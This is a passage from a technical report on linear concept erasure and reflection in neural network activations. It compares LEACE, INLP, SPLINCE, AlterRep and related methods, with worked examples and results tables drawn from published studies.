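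For INLP with a least-squares classifier, the first weight vector is Σxx⁻¹Σxz. With Σxx⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], this equals (0.5, −0.5). The classifier subtracts x2 from x1 to isolate e, which makes sense for prediction. Removing the component along this direction replaces both entries with their average, (x1 + x2)/2, and each entry then has a covariance of 0.25 with the label. A linear regression can now explain 5% of the label's variance, down from 25%, so INLP runs another round. All the activations now lie on the diagonal line where the two entries are equal, so the second classifier's weights must point along that line. Removing the component along it sends every activation to (0, 0). The average squared change from the original activations is their total variance, 2 + 1 = 3.

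| Edit | (x1, x2) becomes | The point (3, 2) becomes | Covariance with the label | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | (x2, x2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Projection along the mean difference | (0, x2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| INLP, one round | both entries (x1 + x2)/2 | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 |

INLP has destroyed x2, which had no linear relationship with the concept. An activation with hundreds of entries would lose only a small part of its content in two rounds, but the unnecessary loss would have the same cause.

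LEACE and orthogonal projection both preserve x2 exactly, so the advantage of LEACE is narrower than it might appear from the table. He and colleagues note that projections which delete the same direction lead to identical predictions if someone then retrains an unregularised linear model on the result. LEACE's smaller change to the activations matters when the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights and cannot adapt. Those weights developed on activations where x1 usually followed x2, as it still does after LEACE.

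### Oracle LEACE

LEACE has to estimate the concept from the activation. If an editor knows the true label of every input, a still smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* gives the formula, which for a yes-or-no concept labelled 0 or 1 is

h' = h + (p − z)δ

With groups of equal size, this subtracts half the difference in means from every input that has the concept and adds the same amount to every input that lacks it. Both group averages move to their midpoint, and the variation within each group doesn't change. In the two-dimensional example, x1 rises or falls by 0.5, so the average squared change is only 0.25.

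The drawback is that the edit depends on the label and can leave traces of it. If an activation's values are always whole numbers and the group averages differ by 0.5, oracle LEACE subtracts 0.25 from the group with the concept and adds 0.25 to the other. Every input with the concept then has a fractional part of 0.75, and every input without it has one of 0.25. No linear classifier can use this difference, but a nonlinear one could read the label perfectly. EleutherAI, a research group, saw a similar effect in preliminary experiments, where deep networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It advises using the oracle version only on the activations of a trained model whose weights stay fixed. Ordinary LEACE computes the new activation from the old one alone, so it cannot add information about the label.

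### Concept scrubbing

After a concept is erased at one layer, the next layer can recover it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove a measure of an object's spatial extent from the output of one block of the network. On held-out data, a linear probe explained 90% of the variation in this measure before the edit and essentially none after it. Yet within one attention component, a probe could read the measure nearly as well as it could without the edit.

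The edit applied to the average of the activations across an input's tokens, so individual tokens may still have carried the information. The network could have used them to rebuild the old representation or to form a different one, and the probes could not distinguish between these two possibilities.

"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" addresses this problem with concept scrubbing, a procedure that erases the concept at every layer. The layers are edited in order because each edit changes what later layers receive. At each layer, the procedure runs the model with all the earlier edits in place, fits LEACE to the resulting activations, and applies it before moving on.

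The LEACE paper uses scrubbing to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. For a concept with k categories, LEACE deletes at most k − 1 dimensions per layer, so scrubbing removes only a small fraction of each activation. The paper compares scrubbing with deleting the same number of random dimensions and with SAL, an earlier method that uses orthogonal projection to delete the directions that covary most with the label.

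The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model had a prediction loss of 0.69 bits per byte of text, both without any edit and after random dimensions were deleted. Scrubbing with LEACE raised the loss to 1.73, and scrubbing with SAL raised it to 3.24. A predictor that uses only how common each token is would score 2.90.

The models evidently depend on something that scrubbing removes, but the size of the increase is hard to interpret. LEACE and SAL both erase the linear information about parts of speech, so at least part of SAL's larger increase must be collateral damage. LEACE may also cause some, because it makes the smallest possible change at each layer without accounting for which changes affect the model most. The random baseline is also easy to exceed, because a few random dimensions out of thousands usually contain little that the model needs.

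In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure how much two concepts overlap. They erase one with LEACE and record how much less accurately a probe predicts the other. If the probe loses half of its advantage over a constant guess, the interference score is 0.5.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Linear erasure does not protect against nonlinear classifiers. Suppose the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a concept, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lack it. Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear classifier can separate them. But multiplying the two entries gives 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. After INLP erased gender from the GloVe vectors, a small nonlinear network still recovered it with 85% accuracy.

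A classifier can reveal an erased concept despite the guarantee, even if all its scores are linear. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, consider a classifier that computes a linear score for each corner of the square in the last example and picks the corner with the highest score. Its choice reveals the concept. They proved that, under some assumptions, a classifier with only two outputs cannot leak much in this way, but that result does not cover a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. The four-corner example refutes earlier researchers' argument that a language model's final layer could not recover an erased concept because the layer is linear. An ordinary classifier will not necessarily leak the concept, though, and the classifiers that recovered gender almost completely in the paper's experiments had been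 trained to do so.

Newer methods also try to prevent nonlinear probes from recovering the concept. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three kinds of nonlinear probe predicted gender from edited activations of short biographies only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the majority gender. The experiment doesn't guarantee the same result for other probes.

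The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the edit. On new inputs from the same source, the group averages will differ slightly by chance. He and colleagues show that when the original signal is strong, the remaining squared gap, measured in whitened units, is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of entries in the activation and n is the number of inputs used for fitting. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as much data. They also warn against the common check of training a probe on the edited fitting data and confirming that it performs at chance. LEACE guarantees that result on the fitting data, so it is no evidence about new inputs.

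Inputs unlike the data used to fit LEACE can cause larger errors. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE copies x2 into the first entry because x2 had no covariance with the label in that data. If x2 carries the concept in a new type of text, the edited activation contains the concept in both entries, whereas orthogonal projection would have left it in only one.

Even on the fitting data, erasure can fail within subgroups. *Null It Out* gives the example of a dataset of people from several professions, where a linear classifier may be unable to predict gender across the whole dataset but still able to predict it among the nurses. He et al. proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when two labels are associated. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% of the men are. A score of 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else reveals nothing about gender beyond what profession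 reveals, but it averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Linear erasure of gender across the whole dataset requires those averages to be equal, so a linear score that still tracks profession must also vary with gender among nurses or among non-nurses.

Linear erasure does not determine how a model will behave. Projection at β = 1 removes the whole component along the concept direction. At β = 0.99, 1% of the component remains, and a new probe can compensate by multiplying its weight by 100. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) makes the general point that a reversible edit preserves every linear score, however much it shrinks the activations. In practice, limited data and regularisation can make the shrunken component harder for a probe to find. But by the formal definition, β = 0.99 erases nothing linearly, while β = 1 can erase the concept completely. The model's later layers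 have fixed weights, so they would probably respond to the two edits in almost the same way.

Those layers also respond to the level at which LEACE leaves the concept. LEACE preserves the overall average, so that level depends on the mix of inputs used to fit LEACE. In the number-line example, the two groups were the same size, so both would end up averaging 4. With nine trait-free inputs for every one with the trait, both would average 2.4, close to the neutral value of 2. A linear probe couldn't read the trait in either case, but the model could behave quite differently.

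## The side effects of concept erasure

Concept erasure can destroy information about other things, leave the concept readable by other means, or add new patterns to the data. INLP destroys far more information than LEACE because it usually deletes many more directions. But LEACE has all three problems to some degree, and it can destroy a lot of information when the concept is correlated with the task the activations are used for.

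### Lost information

INLP deletes the directions that its classifiers find, so it can only be as precise as those classifiers. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that they can be imprecise even when an activation has separate entries for the concept and for the main task, and the concept's entries predict it perfectly. A classifier trained to predict the concept will still put weight on the main-task entries if they help with the hardest cases.

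This happens because, among the planes that separate the classes perfectly, a support vector machine picks the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the plane to the nearest inputs. Logistic regression approaches the same plane if training runs long enough. If the main-task entries help separate the few inputs nearest the plane, tilting the plane to use those entries widens the margin.

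INLP then projects along the tilted direction. Suppose the first entry of an activation encodes profession, the second encodes gender, and a hiring model's output depends only on whether the first is positive. The gender classifier has weights (0.6, 0.8). Two people with the same profession but different genders have activations (1, 2) and (1, −2). Projection changes these to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The hiring model's output didn't depend on gender before the edit, but now the two people get opposite results.

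In the extreme case, the classifier puts all its weight on the main-task entries. INLP's first step then leaves the concept untouched and damages the main-task information, deleting it entirely if it occupies only one entry. Later rounds cannot repair this because each one only deletes more, until nothing is left.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the concept in the first place. They obtained these by training on data in which the concept never varied. Erasing the concept should not affect such a classifier, but INLP did:

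- **Number words.** The task was to detect number words in a sentence, and the concept was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the same as guessing. It fell sooner when the two labels were more closely correlated.
- **Contradictions.** The task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Accuracy again fell to the level of guessing, except when the labels were uncorrelated.
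- **Tweets.** Erasing the author's gender or race reduced two classifiers of tweets to below 60% accuracy, with the same exception.

Stopping early could make the classifier more sensitive to sentence length. In the number-word test, when the two labels agreed on 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop after several rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit. The theorem does not cover LEACE, which moves activations along the difference in means rather than along a classifier's weights.

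These results cast doubt on an influential use of INLP. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased a linguistic property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They took a large drop as evidence that BERT uses the property. Kumar and colleagues showed that accuracy can also drop when a model does not use the erased property.

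Amnesic probing has two controls for collateral damage. One deletes the same number of random directions. The other attaches the erased label to each activation as an extra vector and retrains the output layer. If accuracy then recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage.

Deleting 264 directions to erase coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered BERT's word accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. As a control, deleting 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Other information was present but unused. A probe could read where phrases begin and end with over 80% accuracy, yet erasing this information did not lower word accuracy.

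The results for dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relations between words, were much less clear. INLP deleted 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 7.1%. Deleting random directions lowered it to 12.3%, and restoring the labels brought it back only to 73.8%.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with all three erasure methods. The table shows BERT's word accuracy, which was 94.1% before any edit.

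| Property | Method | After erasure | After random deletion | After restoring the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | INLP | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| | Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Fine parts of speech | INLP | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
| | Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Coarse parts of speech | INLP | 73.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
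| | Mean projection | 86.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

For two of the three properties, random deletion did more damage than INLP. This mainly shows that INLP had deleted too much for the control to be informative, not that its directions were unimportant. INLP used 779 directions for dependency labels and 765 for fine parts of speech. Deleting that many random directions would leave none of BERT's 768 dimensions in the first case and three in the second. INLP's own directions can overlap, so it may have left slightly more.

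Mean projection and LEACE delete about one direction per category. Deleting that many random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while erasure lowered it by 4 to 29 points. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back in every case. This is much better evidence that BERT uses the properties, and it suggests that most of the damage in the original experiments came from using INLP.

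Researchers have also used INLP to reduce social bias in language models. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) compared it with other methods on BERT and GPT-2. Most of the edited models became worse at predicting ordinary text. The worst result came from another method, SentenceDebias, which doubled GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word. INLP reduced measured stereotyping in four of six tests covering gender, race and religion, left it unchanged in one and increased it in one.

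### The cost of LEACE when labels are correlated

LEACE deletes few directions, but it cannot avoid damage when the concept is correlated with the task. He et al. showed this with chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

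AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. After LEACE, the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while that of a nonlinear classifier fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Most of the information about the disease was therefore still there, but linear classifiers could no longer use it well.

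This is the same conflict as in the earlier example of gender and nursing. Most patients with tubes have the disease, so patients with and without tubes can have the same average score only if those with tubes score lower than other patients with the same diagnosis.

Suppose a linear score averages 0 for healthy patients without a tube and 1 for sick patients without one. If the gap between sick and healthy is the same for tube patients, their scores must average −0.77 when healthy and 0.23 when sick for patients with and without tubes to have the same overall average, 0.11. Sick patients with a tube then score, on average, much closer to healthy patients without a tube than to sick patients without one.

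The classifiers showed this reversal. Before the edit, the linear classifier distinguished sick patients with tubes from healthy patients without them more easily (AUROC 0.949) than it distinguished sick patients without tubes from the same healthy group (0.886), probably because it was using the tube as a shortcut. After LEACE, the AUROC was 0.614 for sick patients with tubes and 0.808 for those without. The classifier had been biased towards finding disease in patients with tubes, and the edit left it biased against doing so. Its behaviour overshot even though the erasure worked as designed.

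The effect is small when the correlation is weak. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, most of which were weakly related. Most of the linear classifiers' loss came from comparisons across the groups that LEACE had equalised, but this part averaged only 0.011 to 0.014.

### What remains readable

Nonlinear classifiers can often recover a concept after linear erasure. On new face images, LEACE left linear classifiers close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554. Small neural networks trained on the same edited activations reached 0.863 to 0.903.

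The erased concept can also survive in the distances between activations. In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) used RLACE to remove gender bias from BERT's word activations. They excluded explicitly gendered words and studied words that BERT associates with one gender, such as "captain" and "lipstick". A linear probe's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 99.95% to 48.7%.

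They then measured how closely the share of biased words among each word's 100 nearest neighbours tracked the word's own original bias. The correlation fell only from 0.638 to 0.601, which means that words sharing a stereotype were still close together. Deleting one of 768 dimensions changes most distances very little, so LEACE would probably give a similar result for a yes-or-no concept, although Levy and colleagues did not test this.

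The subgroup problem described earlier also appeared in the radiographs. A nonlinear classifier given each patient's diagnosis could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Its AUROC was 0.870 before LEACE and 0.771 after.

A simple audit would have missed this. Predicting which patients have tubes from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886. A classifier given only the edited activations reached 0.804, so the activations appear to contain no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. He and colleagues therefore recommend testing for the concept separately within each category of the task.

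Methods that try to stop every possible classifier face a trade-off. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures it in bits of information. Let h be the original activation, h' the edited one and z the concept label. I(a; b) is the information that a and b share, and H(h | z) is the uncertainty about the activation that remains for someone who knows the label. For any edit,

I(h'; h) = I(h'; z) + I(h'; h | z) − I(h'; z | h)

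The last term is zero because the edit uses only the activation, so the label adds nothing once the activation is known. The middle term cannot exceed H(h | z). Perfect erasure makes I(h'; z) zero, which leaves

I(h'; h) ≤ H(h | z)

Any information that an edit keeps beyond this limit must be information about the concept.

Suppose there are four equally likely activations, two with the concept and two without it. Identifying one of the four takes 2 bits, and the concept label accounts for 1 of them. A perfect eraser can therefore keep at most 1 bit. It can reach this limit by pairing each activation that has the concept with one that lacks it and sending both to the same output.

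LEACE can keep too much information in such a case. Let the activations with the concept be (2, 1) and (2, −1), and those without it (−2, 2) and (−2, −2). LEACE sets the first entry to zero for all four. The second entry averages zero in both groups, so no linear classifier can detect the concept. But its absolute value is 1 with the concept and 2 without it, which always reveals the label. The four outputs are still distinct, so LEACE has kept both bits of information. The paper illustrates the same failure with its own four-point example.

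An eraser can reach the limit if the activations in the two groups have matching probabilities. If one group's two activations are equally likely and the other's have probabilities of 90% and 10%, no one-to-one pairing can hide the concept, and perfect erasure must lose more information. The proof also assumes a finite set of possible activations, each belonging to only one group, which is only approximately true of real activations.

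In the paper's tests on artificial data, INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked the concept. Two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid the concept but lost most of the other information. The pairing method reached the theoretical limit when the groups had matching probabilities.

### Structure added to the data

Erasure can also reintroduce the labels into a dataset in a different form. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, proved this for mean projection. The proof concerns a classifier that assigns each item to the group with the nearer average, with both averages computed after leaving that item out.

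After mean projection, both groups have the same average, c. Suppose the left-out item x belongs to a group of n items. The average of the other n − 1 items in its group is

c' = (nc − x)/(n − 1)

Subtracting c from both sides gives

c' − c = −(x − c)/(n − 1)

Leaving out x therefore moves its own group's average away from x, while the other group's average stays at c. The distance from x to its own group's average is now n/(n − 1) times its distance to the other group's average. The classifier therefore picks the wrong group unless x lies exactly at c, where the two distances are equal.

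For example, suppose two groups of five items both average 10, and one item has the value 14. The other four items in its group average 9. The item is 5 away from their average and 4 away from the other group's average, so the classifier assigns it to the other group.

Johansson then ran experiments with INLP on product reviews labelled positive or negative, and on random numbers with arbitrary labels. After INLP erased the label information from the reviews, new classifiers predicted the labels of held-out reviews with far less than 50% accuracy. With simple word-count features, accuracy dropped to about zero almost immediately. With BERT activations, the drop took more rounds of INLP, especially on larger datasets.

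An item's nearest neighbour also tended to have the opposite label, especially when the activations had many more dimensions than there were items. In such cases, an algorithm that split the items into two groups, making the members of each group as different from one another as possible, often recovered the original labels perfectly. It could do this even for the random data, where the labels were unrelated to the numbers until INLP used them.

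The problem arises when researchers fit the projection on the same items they then analyse or publish. The projection depends on every item's label, and forcing the group averages to match makes the items dependent on one another. Johansson points out that fitting the projection on separate data avoids this. He and his colleagues used separate data, so this dependence does not explain why their classifiers could still detect the erased concepts.

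Johansson did not test LEACE, but the result for the nearest-average classifier should apply to it too. The proof requires only that the two groups have equal averages, and LEACE also equalises them on its fitting data.

This is an overshoot in the dataset, because successful erasure should leave a classifier at 50% accuracy, and flipping the predictions of a classifier that is nearly always wrong recovers the label almost every time. But the pattern only appears when someone compares an item with the others used to fit the projection. A language model processing a new input has no access to those other activations. The new activation's component along v has been set to the same value as for every other input, so the opposite-label pattern should not make the model behave as if the concept were reversed.

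Edits that use each item's own label can add structure even in data they weren't fitted on. He and colleagues tested a method that uses the labels to subtract the difference in means, much like oracle LEACE. In the radiographs, part of that difference came from the disease rather than the tube, so subtracting all of it pushed tube patients too far relative to others with the same diagnosis. After the edit, a nonlinear classifier detected the tube within each diagnosis better than before, by 0.066 to 0.142 AUROC depending on the model.

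### Limiting the damage

One response to the loss of useful information is to specify what the edit must preserve. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced a version of LEACE known as SPLINCE or SPLICE. If y is the label for the main task, it requires

Cov(h', z) = 0 and Cov(h', y) = Cov(h, y)

It uses the edit that changes the activations least while satisfying both conditions. They can both hold unless the concept and task covariances point in the same direction.

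In the earlier two-dimensional example, LEACE sent (x1, x2) to (x2, x2). Suppose the task's covariance with the activation is (0.6, 0.3). LEACE changes it to (0.3, 0.3). SPLINCE would send (x1, x2) to (2x2, x2), which preserves the covariance but doubles the average squared change from 1 to 2. SPLINCE does this by amplifying x2 and recovers none of the information from x1 that LEACE removed, so it offers no advantage over LEACE when an unregularised linear classifier is retrained on the result.

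The difference matters when a language model's output layer stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of three Llama models to remove gender stereotypes about professions while preserving factual gender, such as "waiter" versus "waitress". They measured the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of the model writing "he" instead of "she", where 1 means no effect.

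| Model | Edit | Effect of stereotype | Effect of factual gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.2 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

LEACE weakened the models' reliance on factual gender. SPLINCE preserved more of that reliance than LEACE did in every model, but in the two Llama 2 models it raised it well above the original level. Preserving a covariance evidently does not guarantee that a model's behaviour stays the same.

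Every edit also moved the effect of stereotypes slightly below the neutral value of 1, reversing it. On a logarithmic scale, the reversed effect was about 9% to 18% as strong as the original. This reversal may be the same phenomenon as in the radiographs. Stereotyped and factual gender are correlated, so an edit that removes the overall association with stereotypes while keeping factual gender can reverse the association among professions with the same factual score.

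He and colleagues show that SPLINCE cannot avoid this conflict, because it still equalises the overall averages. They propose erasing the concept only within each category of the task. In the radiographs, this meant removing the differences between patients with and without tubes who had the same diagnosis. The linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs recovered from 0.731 to 0.865, while a nonlinear classifier could detect the tube within a diagnosis about as well as after LEACE. The drawback is that the activations still contain whatever information the diagnosis gives about the tube.

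Suppressing a concept can also have very minor side effects, at least by the measures researchers have used. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen job applicants. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests. But when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

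They found race and gender directions from the differences in means between the two groups on a separate set of artificial examples. At every layer and token, they set the component along each direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit also reduced racial bias when the only clue to a candidate's race was the college they attended.

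Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by 0.1 and 0.5 points in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two versions of Gemma-3. In settings where the models had shown no bias, their average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. In preliminary tests, using zero as the neutral value worked for the first two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

This is good evidence that an edit can suppress a bias without reversing it, but it is not a test of LEACE. Karvonen and Marks used one direction for each attribute at each layer and judged the edit by the models' hiring decisions. They did not try to make race and gender unreadable from the activations. An employer that only wants fair decisions may not need that, but a hospital that wants to publish activations computed from its patients' data does.

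## Reflection: turning a concept into its counterpart

Reflection moves an activation across a dividing plane instead of onto it. Projection and LEACE are meant to remove a network's information about a concept, whereas reflection replaces it with wrong information. That makes reflection easier to test, because researchers can say in advance what the network should do. For example, if BERT treats "the author" as plural after reflection, it should predict "are" as the next word. Researchers first tried reflection on grammatical number, which has only two values, with plural the clear counterpart of singular.

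### Flipping grammar in BERT

Ravfogel and colleagues called their editing method AlterRep. In the skater sentence, it made BERT process the blank as if it were on the wrong side of the relative clause's boundary. For each of the eight directions found by INLP, AlterRep gave the component the sign typical of the chosen side, "inside" or "outside", and multiplied it by four. A component c became 4|c| or −4|c|, whatever its original sign. AlterRep thus sends every input to the chosen side, whereas plain reflection reverses every component and so moves inputs from each side of the plane to the other.

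The sentences used to find the directions were all in the past tense, because past-tense verbs like "liked" have the same form for singular and plural subjects. The directions were therefore unlikely to carry information about grammatical number, which would have let the edit change the verb directly.

They measured the probability that BERT gave to the wrong verb, counting only "is" and "are", in sentences where the two nouns differed in number. This probability averaged 8% before any edit. Falsely encoding that the blank was inside the clause raised it by up to 14 percentage points, in layer 7. Encoding that the blank was outside, as it really was, lowered it by at most 2 points, in layer 6, but there was little room for improvement. On the sentences BERT had originally got wrong, the reduction reached 16 points.

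The edit made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, as English grammar predicts. Editing eight random directions produced no meaningful pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well.

Even so, BERT still usually chose the right verb after the edit. The clause boundary only helps it work out which noun the verb agrees with, and it may have other ways of doing that. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, flipped the number of the subject itself. They applied the proportional formula along several directions at once:

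h' = h − β[(h·v₁)v₁ + … + (h·vₖ)vₖ]

They tried β values of 2, 3 and 5 with two, four or eight directions. The pattern was the same in every setting, and they focused on β = 5 with eight directions because it had the largest effect. As with AlterRep, setting β to 5 left each flipped component four times its original size.

They measured how often BERT preferred the correct verb. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, a model that has lost all information about number should be right about half the time. If its accuracy is near zero, the model must still have that information and be using it to choose the wrong verb.

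Editing every position in layer 8 reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%. Editing only the subject's position reduced it to 57.5%, because in some sentences other words also show whether the subject is singular or plural. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" shows that the author is singular. In sentences without such a clue, editing the subject alone in any layer up to the sixth brought accuracy close to zero. In sentences with one, neither editing the subject alone nor editing both the subject and the extra verb had any effect, because BERT had spread the information to other positions.

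In layers 10 to 12, even editing every position had no effect at first. Hao and Linzen suspected they had learned the directions in the wrong place. When they learned the directions from the position of the missing verb instead, editing layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%. An ineffective reflection is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a concept. Hao and Linzen got similar results with 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting points.

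To look for side effects, Hao and Linzen applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted those words as well as before, whereas the same edit along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity by 52.8 on average. They concluded that the number directions encode number and little else. The proportional rule may also have limited side effects, because it subtracts almost nothing from a word with almost no component along v.

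These experiments are good evidence that reflection can produce a concept's counterpart, but they can't show the effect of overshooting it. At β = 5, the edit pushed the activations well past their usual values for the opposite grammatical number. But English has only singular and plural, so a choice between "is" and "are" looks the same whether the edit just reaches "plural" or goes far beyond it.

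### Comparing reflection with removal

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared AlterRep with INLP and other methods on subject-verb agreement in BERT. They scored each edit in three ways:

- **Completeness** is how fully the edit changes the target concept, here the number of the subject.
- **Selectivity** is how little it changes other concepts. They used the number of a nearby noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys [blank] the door".
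- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S). An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but incomplete, so it gets a low score.

They measured completeness and selectivity with validation probes, which they trained on unedited activations from sentences that played no part in fitting the edits. Let p be the probability that the probe gives to "singular" after an edit. For a reflection that aims at "singular", completeness is simply p. For removal, the ideal is a probe that finds both numbers equally likely, so completeness is

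1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The selectivity score is 1 − |q' − q|/m, where q and q' are the other probe's probabilities before and after the edit, and m is the largest possible change from q.

The table gives scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength. FGSM was the best of three gradient-based methods, which adjust an activation until a nonlinear probe predicts the other grammatical number.

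| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterpart, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterpart, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep also had the clearest effect on behaviour. The unedited model chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep reduced this to near zero at most strengths. But it had an advantage only in layers 10 to 12. In layers 1 to 9 the gradient-based methods were more reliable, perhaps because BERT encodes number less linearly there. The removal methods performed worst in nearly every layer.

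Reflection has a wider target than removal, although Canby and colleagues argue that their framework treats the two kinds of edit equally because it uses the same probes and data for both. Many probes convert a score, the log-odds, into a probability. With such a probe, reflection reaches a completeness of 0.9 at any score above about 2.2, so an edit that goes much too far still gets full marks. Removal needs a score between about −0.2 and 0.2 to reach the same completeness, so an edit that is slightly off-centre fails.

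AlterRep worked best at α = 0.1, which fits this account. The original study used 4. If the scale means the same in both studies, 0.1 corresponds to β = 1.1 for a flipped component, which is barely stronger than projection. Moving the component slightly past zero was enough to make the probe's predictions certain.

The removal score also mixes two things that this report treats separately, whether information about a concept survives and the level at which the edit leaves the concept. INLP's score of 0.33 means that, on average, the probe still gave a probability of about 83% to one of the two options, singular or plural, though not necessarily the correct one. If an edit destroyed all information about number and the probe then gave every subject an 83% chance of being singular, completeness would be only 0.34, even though no probe could tell singular subjects from plural ones.

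About 70% of the subjects in the data were singular, so a probe might well predict singular when an activation doesn't encode grammatical number. Canby and colleagues reply that a frozen probe's output should reflect what BERT's activation encodes, not the most common answer, and should favour neither singular nor plural in that case. This is a reasonable definition of a neutral value, but INLP wasn't designed to reach one.

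Some information probably survived. INLP and RLACE scored higher on completeness with linear validation probes than with nonlinear ones, as expected if they had removed the linear information but left some of the nonlinear information.

### Whether absence exists

Canby and colleagues offer a different explanation for the low removal scores. Making "the boy" plural gives "the boys", which occurs in real text, but no English sentence has a subject with its number removed. Projection may therefore create activations unlike any the probe was trained on, and the probe's output on them may mean little. On this view, a better removal method would not help, because the problem is the idea of removing number.

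This could explain why AlterRep and INLP scored so differently with the same classifiers, but so could the narrower target for removal, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. English also comes closer to supplying the missing sentences than Canby and colleagues allow. For example, "The sheep [blank] in the field" doesn't show whether there is one sheep or several. If the probe gave singular and plural about 50% each for such sentences but was confident about projected activations, then projection would be failing to reach a state that BERT does have. If the probe was just as confident about the sheep sentences, the fault would lie more with the probe.

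The explanation doesn't apply well to traits such as caution. Every English subject is singular or plural, but most text is neither cautious nor reckless, and most requests give a model no reason to refuse. Many real inputs therefore lack the trait, and their average is the neutral value. For these traits the argument favors resetting, because resetting an activation to the trait-free mean puts it among familiar ones, while reflecting it past that mean may put it where few real inputs lie. Whether the reflected activation means anything depends on whether the trait has an opposite.

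The result for grammatical number is therefore a reason to distrust projection to zero when a concept has two values and no natural midpoint, but it does little to support using reflection to remove a trait.

### LEACE-Switch

INLP's directions come from classifiers, so AlterRep inherits their habit of picking up unrelated information. Gaintseva and colleagues derived a form of reflection from LEACE instead, and called it LEACE-Switch. LEACE sets the covariance between activation and label to zero. LEACE-Switch keeps its size and reverses its sign:

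Cov(h', z) = −Cov(h, z)

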